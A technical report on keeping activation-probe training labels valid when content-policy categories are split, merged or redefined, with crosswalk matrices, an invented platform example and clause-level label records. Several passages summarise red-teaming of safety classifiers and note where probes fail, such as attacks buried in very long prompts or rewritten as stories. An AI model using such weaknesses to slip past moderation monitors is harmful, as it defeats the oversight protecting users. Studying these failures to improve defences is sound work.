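# Maintaining probe label sets when policy categories are split, merged or redefined

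## Content policies, activation probes and the labels between them

A content policy is a written set of rules about what people may post on a platform or ask an AI model to produce. Companies can't check millions of posts or conversations by hand, so they use classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers a larger AI model has already computed while processing the content, so it adds almost no computation to running that model.

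A company may split a policy category that has grown too broad, merge two that overlap, or keep a category's name but change what it covers. Probes are trained on examples labelled under the policy, not on its text, so each revision raises the question of which old labels still hold and which probes need refitting. No published study appears to follow a set of probes through such a revision. The nearest evidence comes from content moderation, image classification with changing class lists, and research on how many labels probes need, so a fair amount of what can be said about probes is inferred from related settings.

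### From policy text to labelled examples

The smallest unit of a policy is the clause, a numbered statement that forbids, permits or exempts something, such as "offers to sell firearms are not allowed" or "images made for medical teaching are exempt". Policy writers group clauses into categories, and the company enforces and reports on each category as a unit. The full list of categories in one version of the policy is that version's taxonomy.

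*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described these steps for OpenAI's moderation system. The taxonomy had five top-level categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment), most of them with subcategories. Violence had one subcategory for extremely graphic violence and another for threats or support for violence. Medical and sex-education material fell under sexual content but did not count as undesired. The classifier predicted only the five top-level categories and three severe subcategories, so threats of violence were defined in the taxonomy but had no separate output.

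Labellers then apply the taxonomy to real content. Markov and colleagues found that labellers relied on their own judgement when instructions were imprecise, and that the resulting inconsistent labels hindered the model's training. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. A language model can also generate the data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Half the prompts were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons and half were harmless.

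Either way, the result is a label set, which consists of the examples used to train and test the probes and their labels under one version of the policy. In this report's running example, which is invented, a platform has 20,000 text and image examples, each with at most one category. Under version 1 of its policy, 3,000 are labeled Violence, 1,000 Weapon sales, 1,000 Drug sales and 2,000 Adult nudity. The other 13,000 are labeled "no violation".

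### From activations to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that accepts images also cuts each image into small patches. Every token or patch passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token or patch. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama models whose activations ranged from 2,048 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. To get a single vector for a whole post, researchers commonly average the activations over its tokens or use the activation at the last one.

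The simplest probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector for the example, and w is a weight vector of the same length. Their dot product, w·h, is the sum of each entry of h multiplied by the matching entry of w. The bias b is a number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the example belongs to the category.

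Training chooses w and b. Each training example i has an activation h_i and a label y_i, which is 1 if the example belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. Training usually minimises binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as p_i moves away from y_i. Each gradient step changes w in proportion to the sum of (y_i − p_i)h_i over the examples, so an example with label 1 moves w towards its activation and an example with label 0 moves w away from it. The activations depend only on the content and the monitored model, so the policy can influence w only through the labels. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution, but w does not change until someone retrains the probe.

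The same method works for images. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes probes on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text. The probes used averaged activations from the image-processing blocks and from the language layers to test whether a construction photograph contained a worker or an excavator. Success at such a task shows that the activations contain the information in linear form. That is enough for moderation, even though it doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

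### Thresholds and errors

To turn scores into decisions, somebody picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Permitted content above the threshold is a false positive, and violating content below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of permitted content that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of violating content that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

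Suppose the Weapon sales probe flags 950 of the 1,000 weapon-sale examples and 190 of the other 19,000. Its false negative rate is 5%, its false positive rate is 1%, and 83% of its flags are correct. Violations can be much rarer in live traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. If weapon sales were equally rare, a million prompts would contain 400 violations. At the same error rates, the probe would catch 380 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct.

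Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating example scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. But AUROC also covers thresholds nobody would use in production, so Cunningham and colleagues used a variant that is restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the low end. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which concerns requests that combine an image with text, instead reports the false positive rate at a fixed target, because people have to review whatever the system flags.

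A ranking can also transfer to new data when the threshold does not. Sadhu and colleagues held out each of eleven data sets in turn, fitted one direction on the other ten, and scored the held-out set. The mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions. But fixed thresholds from other domains produced false positive rates of up to 77–94%.

Even a near-perfect AUROC does not show what the probe has detected. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Their labels recorded whether planted material was present, not whether the attack worked, and their control tests did not support simply interpreting the score as detection of malicious content. All these measures compare scores with labels, so a test set with version 1 labels can only measure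 how well a probe enforces version 1.

### One probe per category, or one classifier for all

A platform with four categories can fit four probes, each with its own w, b and threshold. Each probe makes a yes-or-no prediction about one category, so two of them can flag the same post. The platform can instead fit a single classifier with five outputs, one per category and one for "no violation". Such a classifier usually applies the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials, so the five probabilities add up to 1.

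The choice between one softmax classifier and separate probes matters when the taxonomy changes. Adding an output to a softmax classifier adds a term to the denominator, which changes every probability, including those for categories that the revision left alone. With separate probes, a team can replace the Violence probe and leave the weights of the Drug sales probe unchanged. Whether it should do so is harder to decide, since violent posts may be among the drug probe's negative examples. Separate probes are already in use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had developed six new cybersecurity probes to track different forms of misuse.

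*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate design, a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses. It has six outputs for categories and a seventh for safe or unsafe, and it takes text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise a text) rather than the activations of a monitored model. The seventh output improved overall accuracy but contradicted the category outputs on about 4% of examples. All seven train jointly, so new labels for one category could presumably shift the scores of the others. Retraining takes less than two minutes, which suggests that computing time is a minor obstacle to keeping such a classifier current. Producing the 26,207 labelled training texts requires more resources.

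### Probes in deployed systems

The main argument for probes is their low overhead. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used a separate language model as a filter, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% overhead. Their two better probes performed between dedicated classifiers with overheads of 2% and 9% relative to the monitored model. One probe keeps a running average of token scores, with an illustrative overhead of 0.1%. The other adds a question about harmful content to the end of the prompt and reads the activation there, with an overhead of about 3%. They had not tested these probes against attackers trying to defeat them.

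That test came in January 2026, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) described a two-stage system to stop users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the final score combines both. In a month-long trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the computation of one in which a language model checked every exchange. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

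The paper also calculates how much computation a probe needs by itself. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Each training label covered a whole exchange, but the probe had to score every token, and a harmful exchange can open with a harmless passage. The team averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the positions where the probe's harm scores were highest. Without these changes, the probe stopped fewer attacks.

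Google DeepMind's probes screen for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported accuracy comparable to that of a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for most cases and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was least certain produced a lower error than using either alone. The choice of threshold depended heavily on judgement about how serious each kind of error is. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

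The probes were weakest on data unlike their training data. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. The probe the team selected, which uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text instead, missed 3%, even though it was trained only on short prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Both January papers cover a single area of misuse in text, so they provide little evidence about probe sets that cover many categories, or images.

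### Why a new policy leaves an old probe unchanged

Publishing a new version of a policy does not change the probe's weights w or bias b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. Retraining requires corrected labels, but *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that relabelling old data after guidelines change is often impractical.

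If a team kept its old probe and had the monitored model process the new policy text before the content, the probe's verdicts would probably change very little. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether probes use a rule supplied this way. Across twenty regulatory domains, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with no rule or with a rule from the wrong domain. They then wrote pairs of rules and pairs of scenarios such that each scenario broke one rule and complied with the other. Existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing, and the best probe trained directly on these cases reached 0.670.

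A language model that takes the policy as a prompt can receive new policy text without retraining, but may not apply it. One such classifier changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with its permissive opposite. A general-purpose model scored 0.849 on their paired cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 0.507 when it had to answer at once.

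### The running example under version 2

The invented platform's new policy splits Violence into several categories and merges the two sales categories into one. It also redefines Adult nudity, which keeps its name but covers different content. The new definition is narrower because it exempts medical and educational images, and wider because it includes drawings, which version 1 allowed.

| Version 1 category | Labelled examples | Change | Version 2 category |
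|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 3,000 | Split | Graphic injury; Threats |
| Weapon sales | 1,000 | Merge | Regulated goods |
| Drug sales | 1,000 | Merge | Regulated goods |
| Adult nudity | 2,000 | Redefinition | Adult nudity, now without medical and educational images and with drawings |
| No violation | 13,000 | Indirect | No violation, now with the exempted images and without the newly forbidden drawings |

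Version 2 changes what belongs in the "no violation" group, although none of its clauses mention that group. Any nude drawings that the platform collected under version 1 are among those 13,000 examples, with the same label as holiday photographs and recipes.

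## Renaming, merging, splitting and redefining: what each does to old labels

A crosswalk shows which old labels a team can convert with software after a revision and which ones someone has to review. It is a matrix M with one row for each old category and one column for each new one. M(i, j) is 1 if some content from old category i could belong in new category j, and 0 otherwise. "No violation" needs its own row and column because revisions also move content into and out of it.

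For the invented platform, the crosswalk looks like this:

| Version 1 label | Examples | Graphic injury | Threats | Regulated goods | Adult nudity | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapon sales | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug sales | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult nudity | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No violation | 13,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

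These entries assume that Graphic injury and Threats together cover everything that Violence covered in version 1, and that Regulated goods covers only the sale of weapons or drugs.

If a row contains a single 1, its labels convert mechanically. If it contains several, the old label becomes a partial label, which narrows the example to a few new categories but doesn't determine which one applies. If every entry is 1, the old label provides no information about the new one. By this count, only 2,000 of the 20,000 labels convert mechanically.

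The old labels are more useful for separate probes, because each probe needs only a yes or no for its own category. A 0 in the matrix makes every example in that row a certain negative for that column's probe. The Regulated goods probe therefore has 2,000 certain positives and 18,000 certain negatives, so its labels are complete. The Graphic injury probe has 17,000 certain negatives and 3,000 undecided examples. The Adult nudity probe has the least complete labels, with 5,000 certain negatives and 15,000 undecided examples. These last two probes have no certain positives.

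A 1 marks a possibility, however rare. Even if only 50 of the 13,000 "no violation" examples are nude drawings, all 13,000 share the same row. Other stored information can narrow the possibilities. Both changes to Adult nudity concern images, so if the platform recorded which examples are text only, it can give those their own rows, each with a single 1. A record of the policy clause each label was based on would narrow them further.

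The zeros can also be wrong. In the running example, each post has at most one category, so a labeller who saw a weapon advert illustrated with a nude drawing would have recorded only Weapon sales. Version 2 also forbids the drawing, so the 0 under Adult nudity is false for that post. A team that stores a separate yes or no for every category largely avoids this problem.

### Renaming and merging

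The table below gives the effect of each kind of change on the labels of the category concerned.

| Change | Old positives | Old negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Convert | Convert |
| Merging, where the new definition is the union of the old ones | Convert | Convert |
| Splitting, with nothing left over | Become partial labels | Convert |
| Narrowing | In doubt | Convert |
| Widening | Convert | In doubt |
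| Adding a category | None exist | In doubt |
| Retiring a category whose content is now permitted | Convert to "no violation" | No longer needed |

Renaming a category is harmless as long as its identifier stays the same. Identifiers did change in Llama Guard, Meta's family of language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The model card for Llama Guard 2 (2024) numbered eleven categories from S1 to S11. The card for the next version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, kept those categories with essentially the same definitions but inserted Defamation at S5, which gave seven of the eleven new codes. S9 changed from Hate to Indiscriminate Weapons. If a team had stored only "S9", without the version, its hate examples would be read as weapons examples under the new list. An automatic check for invalid codes would not catch this, because both lists contain an S9.

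A merge converts exactly only if the new definition is the union of the old ones. If Regulated goods also covered tobacco, the 2,000 old positives would still convert, but the "no violation" row would gain a 1 under Regulated goods, and somebody would have to search 13,000 examples for tobacco adverts. If version 2 instead exempted licensed gun dealers, the negatives would still convert, but the 1,000 weapon positives would need to be rechecked. Policy writers often tidy up definitions when they merge categories, so it is worth comparing the old and new definitions before running the conversion.

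Even an exact merge can destroy information if the team overwrites the old labels. Suppose version 3 separates weapon sales from drug sales again. Chaining two crosswalks means multiplying their matrices and replacing any result above zero with 1. Weapon sales maps to Regulated goods, which maps to both Weapon sales and Drug sales, so the chained row contains two ones. The platform now has 2,000 partial labels and must pay people to redo distinctions it had already recorded under version 1.

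If the platform had kept the original labels, it could have written a crosswalk directly from version 1 to version 3. Assuming the definitions had returned to their old form, each row would contain a single 1, and all 2,000 labels would convert without relabelling. So the finer label should stay in storage, and software should compute the merged label from it when training a probe, marking an example positive if its stored label is either Weapon sales or Drug sales. Examples labelled after the merge will lack the finer distinction unless labellers continue to record it.

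### Splitting

A split turns every old positive into a partial label, which shows that the content belongs somewhere in Violence but not in which new category. The old negatives remain valid, since content outside Violence is also outside every part of it. The platform therefore has 3,000 labels to review rather than 20,000, and some training methods can learn from partial labels directly.

If a fist fight without visible injury counted as Violence in version 1 but is neither Graphic injury nor a Threat under the new definitions, the split is also a narrowing, and the Violence row of the crosswalk needs a 1 under "no violation". The new categories can also overlap, as when somebody posts a threat with a photograph of a wound. Some taxonomies have explicit rules for such cases, without which two careful labellers could divide the same examples differently. For example, *Introducing v0.5 of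 the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) puts responses that encourage creating a weapon of mass destruction under Indiscriminate Weapons and responses that encourage using one under Violent Crimes.

### Narrowing and widening

Narrowing a definition puts old positives in doubt. When the platform exempts medical and educational images, some of its 2,000 Adult nudity examples become permitted. The negatives are unaffected, because anything outside the broad definition is also outside the narrow one. The review is manageable because all the doubtful examples are already labeled Adult nudity.

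Widening a definition puts old negatives in doubt, and the affected ones are much harder to find. Version 1 allowed nude drawings, so labellers had no reason to mark them, and nobody would think to review the "no violation" examples after a change to the nudity policy. Random checks help little, because if 50 of the 13,000 are nude drawings, a sample of 500 would contain about two.

Any drawings that keep label 0 train the probe to pass content that version 2 forbids. If the test set contains the same error, those passes are scored as correct.

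The closest thing to a measurement comes from Llama Guard, which is a full language model rather than a probe. Its taxonomy grew from six categories to eleven between its first and second versions. Meta ran both models on a test set labelled under the new taxonomy and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. The old model scored 0.665 and the new one 0.915. The old model also had the lower false positive rate (2.7% against 4.0%), so its lower score must come from missed violations, as one would expect when a policy widens but the classifier stays the same. Meta attributed the old model's result to the added categories, but Llama Guard 2 was also built on a newer base model, which may explain part of the gap.

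A redefinition can narrow and widen a category at once, as the change to Adult nudity does. Teams are probably also most likely to miss redefinitions, because the category keeps its name and code. A merge or split changes the list of categories, which tends to break something visible in the software.

### Adding and retiring a category

A new category for content that the old policy permitted starts with no positives. Its negatives are also doubtful, because posts labelled "no violation" may break the new rule, and so may posts that broke an old one. In the worst case, the new column contains a 1 in every row and the old labels provide no information about the category. Meta collected more data, some from people and some synthetic, for the categories it added in Llama Guard 3.

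Adding a category may partly split an existing one. One of those categories, Code Interpreter Abuse, includes attempts to break out of the isolated environment in which a model runs code. Meta already listed hacking under Non-Violent Crimes, so some examples that fit the new category may have that label.

Retiring a category is simple if its content becomes permitted and breaks no other rule, because the old positives then become "no violation". They are still worth keeping because they make useful negatives for neighbouring categories and the category may return. If the content moves to another category instead, the retirement is really a merge. In either case, a platform that recorded only one category per example should check the retired positives for other violations that went unrecorded.

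### The MLCommons revision

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, provides a real example of these changes. Vidgen and colleagues defined 13 hazard categories for responses from chat assistants. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defined 12 for version 1.0 of the benchmark, and the AI Alliance describes a later v1.1 suite. The classification below is inferred from comparing the 13-category and 12-category definitions.

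| Category in v0.5 | Difference in v1.0 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Elections; Specialized Advice | One category, which turns on whether advice carries a disclaimer | Merge with redefinition |
| Hate | Covers demeaning or dehumanising people; hate-motivated crimes appear under the two crime categories | Narrowing, with content moved elsewhere |
| Violent Crimes | Examples now include cruelty to animals | Widening or clarification |
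| Sex-Related Crimes | Examples now include bestiality but not prostitution or indecent exposure | Unclear, possibly both narrowing and widening |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | Disordered eating no longer has an explicit exception for "fad" diets | Possible widening |
| Defamation | Covers living people only | Narrowing |
| Sexual Content | Covers pornography and erotic chat; clinical descriptions are acceptable | Apparent narrowing |
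| Intellectual Property | Definition no longer mentions encouraging others to infringe | Possible narrowing |
| Privacy; Indiscriminate Weapons | Same substance | None |

Merging Elections with Specialized Advice changed the test for a violation, so the new category is far from a union of the old ones. In v0.5, a response broke the Elections rule if it contained false information about how, when or where to vote. In v1.0, annotators ignore accuracy and check for a disclaimer or, for electoral matters, a link to an authoritative source. A response that gives the correct polling date without a disclaimer or link was acceptable and is now a violation, while one that gives a false date with a disclaimer was a violation and is now acceptable. Old positives and old negatives are therefore both in doubt, but checking them should be quick for anyone who still has the responses, since a disclaimer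 is easy to spot.

The Hate category shows why finer labels are useful. In v0.5, its subcategories included inflicting physical harm, up to murder and genocide, so a prompt with an old Hate label could now belong to any of at least three categories (Hate, Violent Crimes or Nonviolent Crimes). Hate was also the largest category, with 27,250 of the 43,090 test prompts. But Vidgen and colleagues stored a subcategory with each prompt where one applied, and a crosswalk from subcategories to the new categories would probably resolve many of the old Hate labels. MLCommons commissioned 24,000 new prompts for v1.0, so the revision doesn't show how many old labels would have survived.

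Several entries in the table can't be settled from the definitions. Vidgen and colleagues warned that their v0.5 definitions were not exhaustive, and v1.0 introduces many of its lists with "such as". An example's absence from either version is therefore only weak evidence that the version allowed the content. Cruelty to animals looks like a clarification, because Meta already listed it for Llama Guard 2, which followed the v0.5 taxonomy. There is no similar evidence about prostitution.

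Other gaps lie within a single version. Under v1.0, a damaging falsehood about a living person is unacceptable, and one about somebody who died at least 25 years ago is acceptable. Neither rule covers a falsehood about somebody who died ten years ago. Vidgen and colleagues named the elderly and pregnant people among the groups that the Hate category protects, but their glossary's list of sensitive characteristics includes neither age nor pregnancy. The v1.0 definition has no list. Where the text leaves a question open, the safe entry in a crosswalk is 1, because a wrong 1 only adds unnecessary review, while a wrong 0 leaves wrong labels in the training data.

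The v1.0 annotations will also be hard to convert. Ghosh and colleagues asked annotators only whether a response was unacceptable under any category, which in effect merged all 12 categories into one. Each prompt has a category, but a response to a defamation prompt might be unacceptable because it reveals somebody's address. If a later version permits something that v1.0 forbids, nobody will be able to tell from the labels which responses were unacceptable only for that reason.

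### Llama Guard's lists

Vidgen and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 17 others, including the six categories of the first Llama Guard, and the comparison can serve as a rough crosswalk. Two of the old categories, one for guns and one for controlled substances, correspond only to Non-Violent Crimes, so their positive labels should convert. "Criminal planning" corresponds to at least five of the seven categories tested in their v0.5 benchmark, so its labels are little help in choosing a new category. For Llama Guard 2, Meta relabeled the first version's training set under the new taxonomy but did not state whether people or a model assigned the labels.

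Categories with the same name can have different definitions, even within one release. The Llama Guard 2 model card defines Sexual Content as responses that contain erotica. The default prompt in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a wider definition for the same code, S11, which also prohibits depictions of nude adults. A plain description of a life-drawing class could therefore pass under the model card's definition but fail under the prompt's. The prompt text on Meta's *Llama Guard 3* page also uses the wider wording. A crosswalk should therefore start from the text the labellers saw.

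The Llama Guard and MLCommons lists have since diverged. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) documents a version released in April 2025 that still has a separate Elections category, defined by whether content is factually wrong. Anyone who trains on labels made under that list and tests on AILuminate is applying two different election rules.

### How older classification systems record changes

Medical and statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that health services use to code diagnoses and procedures. Its maintainers never reuse an identifier, which prevents the S9 problem. When they retire a concept, they can link it to current concepts through a "historical association". SAME AS links a duplicate to the concept that survives, so software can swap the codes. POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO links an ambiguous concept to each of its possible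 meanings, and someone has to check the patient's record to choose one. SAME AS corresponds to a row with a single 1, and POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO corresponds to a row with several.

Official industry classifications come with concordances, which are crosswalks in table form. The 2022 edition of the North American Industry Classification System removed the industry for online and mail-order shops and moved those businesses into other retail industries according to what they sell. The old code did not record what they sold, so it maps to many new ones. For economic statistics, a statistician can estimate what share of the old total belongs in each new industry. Shares are much less useful for training a probe, because training usually requires knowing where each example belongs.

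*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) describes a more recent framework, also designed for counting, in which a language model condenses professionals' exchanges with AI systems into standard fields so that institutions can look for patterns of error. The categories in those fields will have to change over time, so the paper proposes that each new category record the earlier category its data belonged to. In one example, "appeal to credit risk data" splits into appeals to regulatory guidance and appeals to internal underwriting assumptions. Both record the original as their parent, so an analyst can add them together and continue the old series. A retired category records where its cases now belong. Every record also includes the version of the categories under which it was made, and a revised set is used only after new reliability checks.

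Tempest-Walters did not test the rule, but for splits it takes little work and is clearly sensible. It keeps totals comparable, though it can't show which of the two new categories an old record belongs to. Redefinitions are more awkward. If version 2 of Adult nudity recorded only version 1 as its parent, an analyst might join the two series and attribute a jump in violations to a change in behaviour, when it came from the platform starting to count drawings. Those drawings were previously labelled "no violation", so to be safe, the parent record for a category should list every old label with a 1 in its column, including that one.

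## Tracing each example to the policy clauses that justify its label

A category label such as Violence doesn't show whether the labeller saw a wound or read a threat, so the crosswalk leaves all 3,000 Violence examples undecided. The labeller usually knew which it was, and if the platform had stored the clause behind each decision, software could now sort most of these examples without another human review.

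Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, turned this idea into a labelling method. Labellers never see the categories. They select the guideline clauses that a text meets, and software converts the clauses into categories afterwards:

labels of x under version v = { r_v(g) : g ∈ G(x) }

Here G(x) is the set of clauses that example x meets, and r_v is a lookup table that gives the category of each clause in version v. In version 1 of the invented policy, the table maps both the injury clause and the threats clause to Violence, while in version 2 it maps them to different categories. If a revision only regroups clauses, the team edits the table and leaves every G(x) unchanged.

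The method is slow. Ruggeri and colleagues tried it on a task where labellers classified sentences as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. One pair of labellers recorded clauses and took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, while another pair recorded only the class and took about 60. The researchers suggest that clause records could limit relabelling when guidelines change, but they kept the guidelines fixed, so that benefit is still untested.

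### What to record

Suppose a post shows a bleeding man, with a caption threatening to do the same to somebody else. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Clauses met | C-014 (serious injury), C-022 (threats) |
| Policy version | 1 |
| Exemptions considered | C-019 (news reporting): does not apply |
| Evidence | Lower left of the image; first six words of the caption |
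| Labeller and date | Reviewer 27, 14 March 2026 |
| Reason | "Open wound; caption threatens a named person" |

The first field should list every clause the post meets. If it listed only C-014, software would wrongly make the post a negative example for the Threats probe.

The policy version is needed as well as the clause identifier because a clause's wording can change while its identifier stays the same. Together, they identify the exact text that the labeller applied. A practitioner interviewed for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), which concerns data for self-driving cars, wanted versioning "so we know which batch followed which version of the rules". *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) requires the version for each annotation, which is safer if a batch can span a policy change.

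An exemption needs its own field because it reverses the result of another clause. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of posts that combine images and text, breaks policies into single conditions and records whether one condition overrides another. It also marks cases as "underdetermined" when missing context could change the outcome. A platform could usefully do the same. If a labeller can't tell whether a nude photograph comes from a medical textbook but has to answer yes or no, whoever revises the policy next won't know that the labeller was unsure.

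The evidence field holds character positions in a text or coordinates in an image, so a later reviewer can go straight to the relevant part. The field also guards against coarse inheritance. *SoK* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for classifying encrypted network traffic, uses this term for copying the label of a whole session onto every connection within it, including unrelated background traffic. A team would make the same error if it trained a probe on single image patches and gave every patch the label of the whole post.

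Names and dates are not enough to trace a label to a policy clause. *VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for medical image data sets, accepts a record that contains only the annotator's identity and either a date or a tool. That makes gaps visible to later users, but it would not show which labels depend on clause C-014. The free-text reason is the least structured field, but it is often the most useful when a new policy adds a distinction, because someone can search it for words like "drawing" or "surgery".

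### Identifiers that survive renumbering

Clause numbers can change meaning between versions, as the code S9 did in Llama Guard's lists, so label records need identifiers that don't depend on the numbering.

Legislatures have the same problem when they renumber articles. OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Naming Convention Version 1.0*, a standard for marking up legal texts, describes an act in which article 2 becomes article 15 and a new article 2 takes its place. The standard gives each article an identifier that follows the current numbering, so that readers can find it, and a permanent one, so that software can track it across versions. A content policy can do the same by showing readers a number such as 3.1 and storing a permanent identifier such as C-022 in the label records.

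A clause keeps its identifier when it moves to another category or is reworded, but rewording changes its version. If writers split a clause in two, they retire the old identifier permanently, as in SNOMED CT, and both new identifiers point back to it. It also helps to store advice on choosing between the replacements. In the Cell Ontology, a standard vocabulary of cell types, the entry for the retired term "cell by function" lists three candidates and a comment on how to choose (*Keep terms up-to-date*).

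*LPG* (2026) describes a moderation language model that outputs the index numbers of the clauses a text violates, which lets a team audit which clauses its flags cite. Those numbers refer to the list of clauses supplied with that text, and the list varies between texts. The stored output soon becomes meaningless unless software immediately converts each number to a permanent identifier.

### Why negatives need records

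Moderation teams usually document the posts they remove. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons for each restriction, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the facts and the ground for the decision among the statement's contents. A post that stays up gets no such statement. So a platform may have good records for its positive examples and none for its negative examples, whose labels a widened definition puts in doubt.

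For most negatives, it is enough to record that a labeller checked the post against the whole of version 1 and found no violation, since listing the reasons why a holiday photograph breaks none of 60 clauses is impractical. For near misses, where the labeller considered a clause and rejected it, the record should include the clause and the reason. For a nude drawing under version 1, the record would be "C-031 (nudity) considered; not met, because the image is a drawing". When version 2 extends C-031 to drawings, a query for rejected uses of that clause returns the post.

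Labellers would probably have to write few such notes, mostly on posts where they would be useful. Two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They agreed on every post in the subset of safe posts but disagreed on 120 in a subset of "near-moderated" ones.

### From the policy change to a review queue

With records in place, the trace takes five steps.

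1. Compare the two policy texts clause by clause, including definitions and exemptions, and match the clauses by permanent identifier. Release notes are no substitute, since they may omit small changes in wording.
2. List the clauses that changed and note how: moved to another category, narrower, wider, new, retired, or only clarified.
3. Query the label records for every example that cites a listed clause, whether the labeller found it met, rejected it or applied it as an exemption.
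4. Convert the labels that the crosswalk settles, this time with clauses rather than categories as its rows. Store each new label beside the old one, as Pinterest does for an expert-labelled test set in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026).
5. Put the remaining examples in a review queue, each with its evidence and the question that the revision raises, such as "is this image medical or educational?"

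The second step requires some judgement. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes clarifications, which should leave existing labels valid, from modifications, which may invalidate them, and recommends recording when each took effect. But policy writers often clarify a clause because labellers have interpreted it differently. In that case, some labels were wrong before the clarification, so the examples that cite the clause should get at least a spot check.

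The query is worth running before anyone approves the new policy, because it gives a moderation team the number of labels in doubt while the wording is still easy to change. Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* tells editors of this shared vocabulary of gene functions to look up every annotation that uses a term before they merge it, and to request a review where the usage doesn't fit the term that will absorb it.

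The Violence split shows what the records can save. Of the 3,000 examples, 2,400 have clause records:

| Clauses in the record | Examples | Graphic injury | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury only | 1,500 | Yes | No |
| Threats only | 700 | No | Yes |
| Both | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| No record | 600 | Review | Review |

Software can convert the 2,400 posts, which gives the Graphic injury probe 1,700 positives and the Threats probe 900. Because 200 posts contain both violations, the platform has to store a separate yes or no for each category instead of one category per post. Reviewers then need to check only the remaining 600 posts instead of all 3,000. The platform could drop those 600, but missing records are rarely spread evenly. If all 600 date from before the platform kept clause records, dropping them would remove the older content from the new probes' data.

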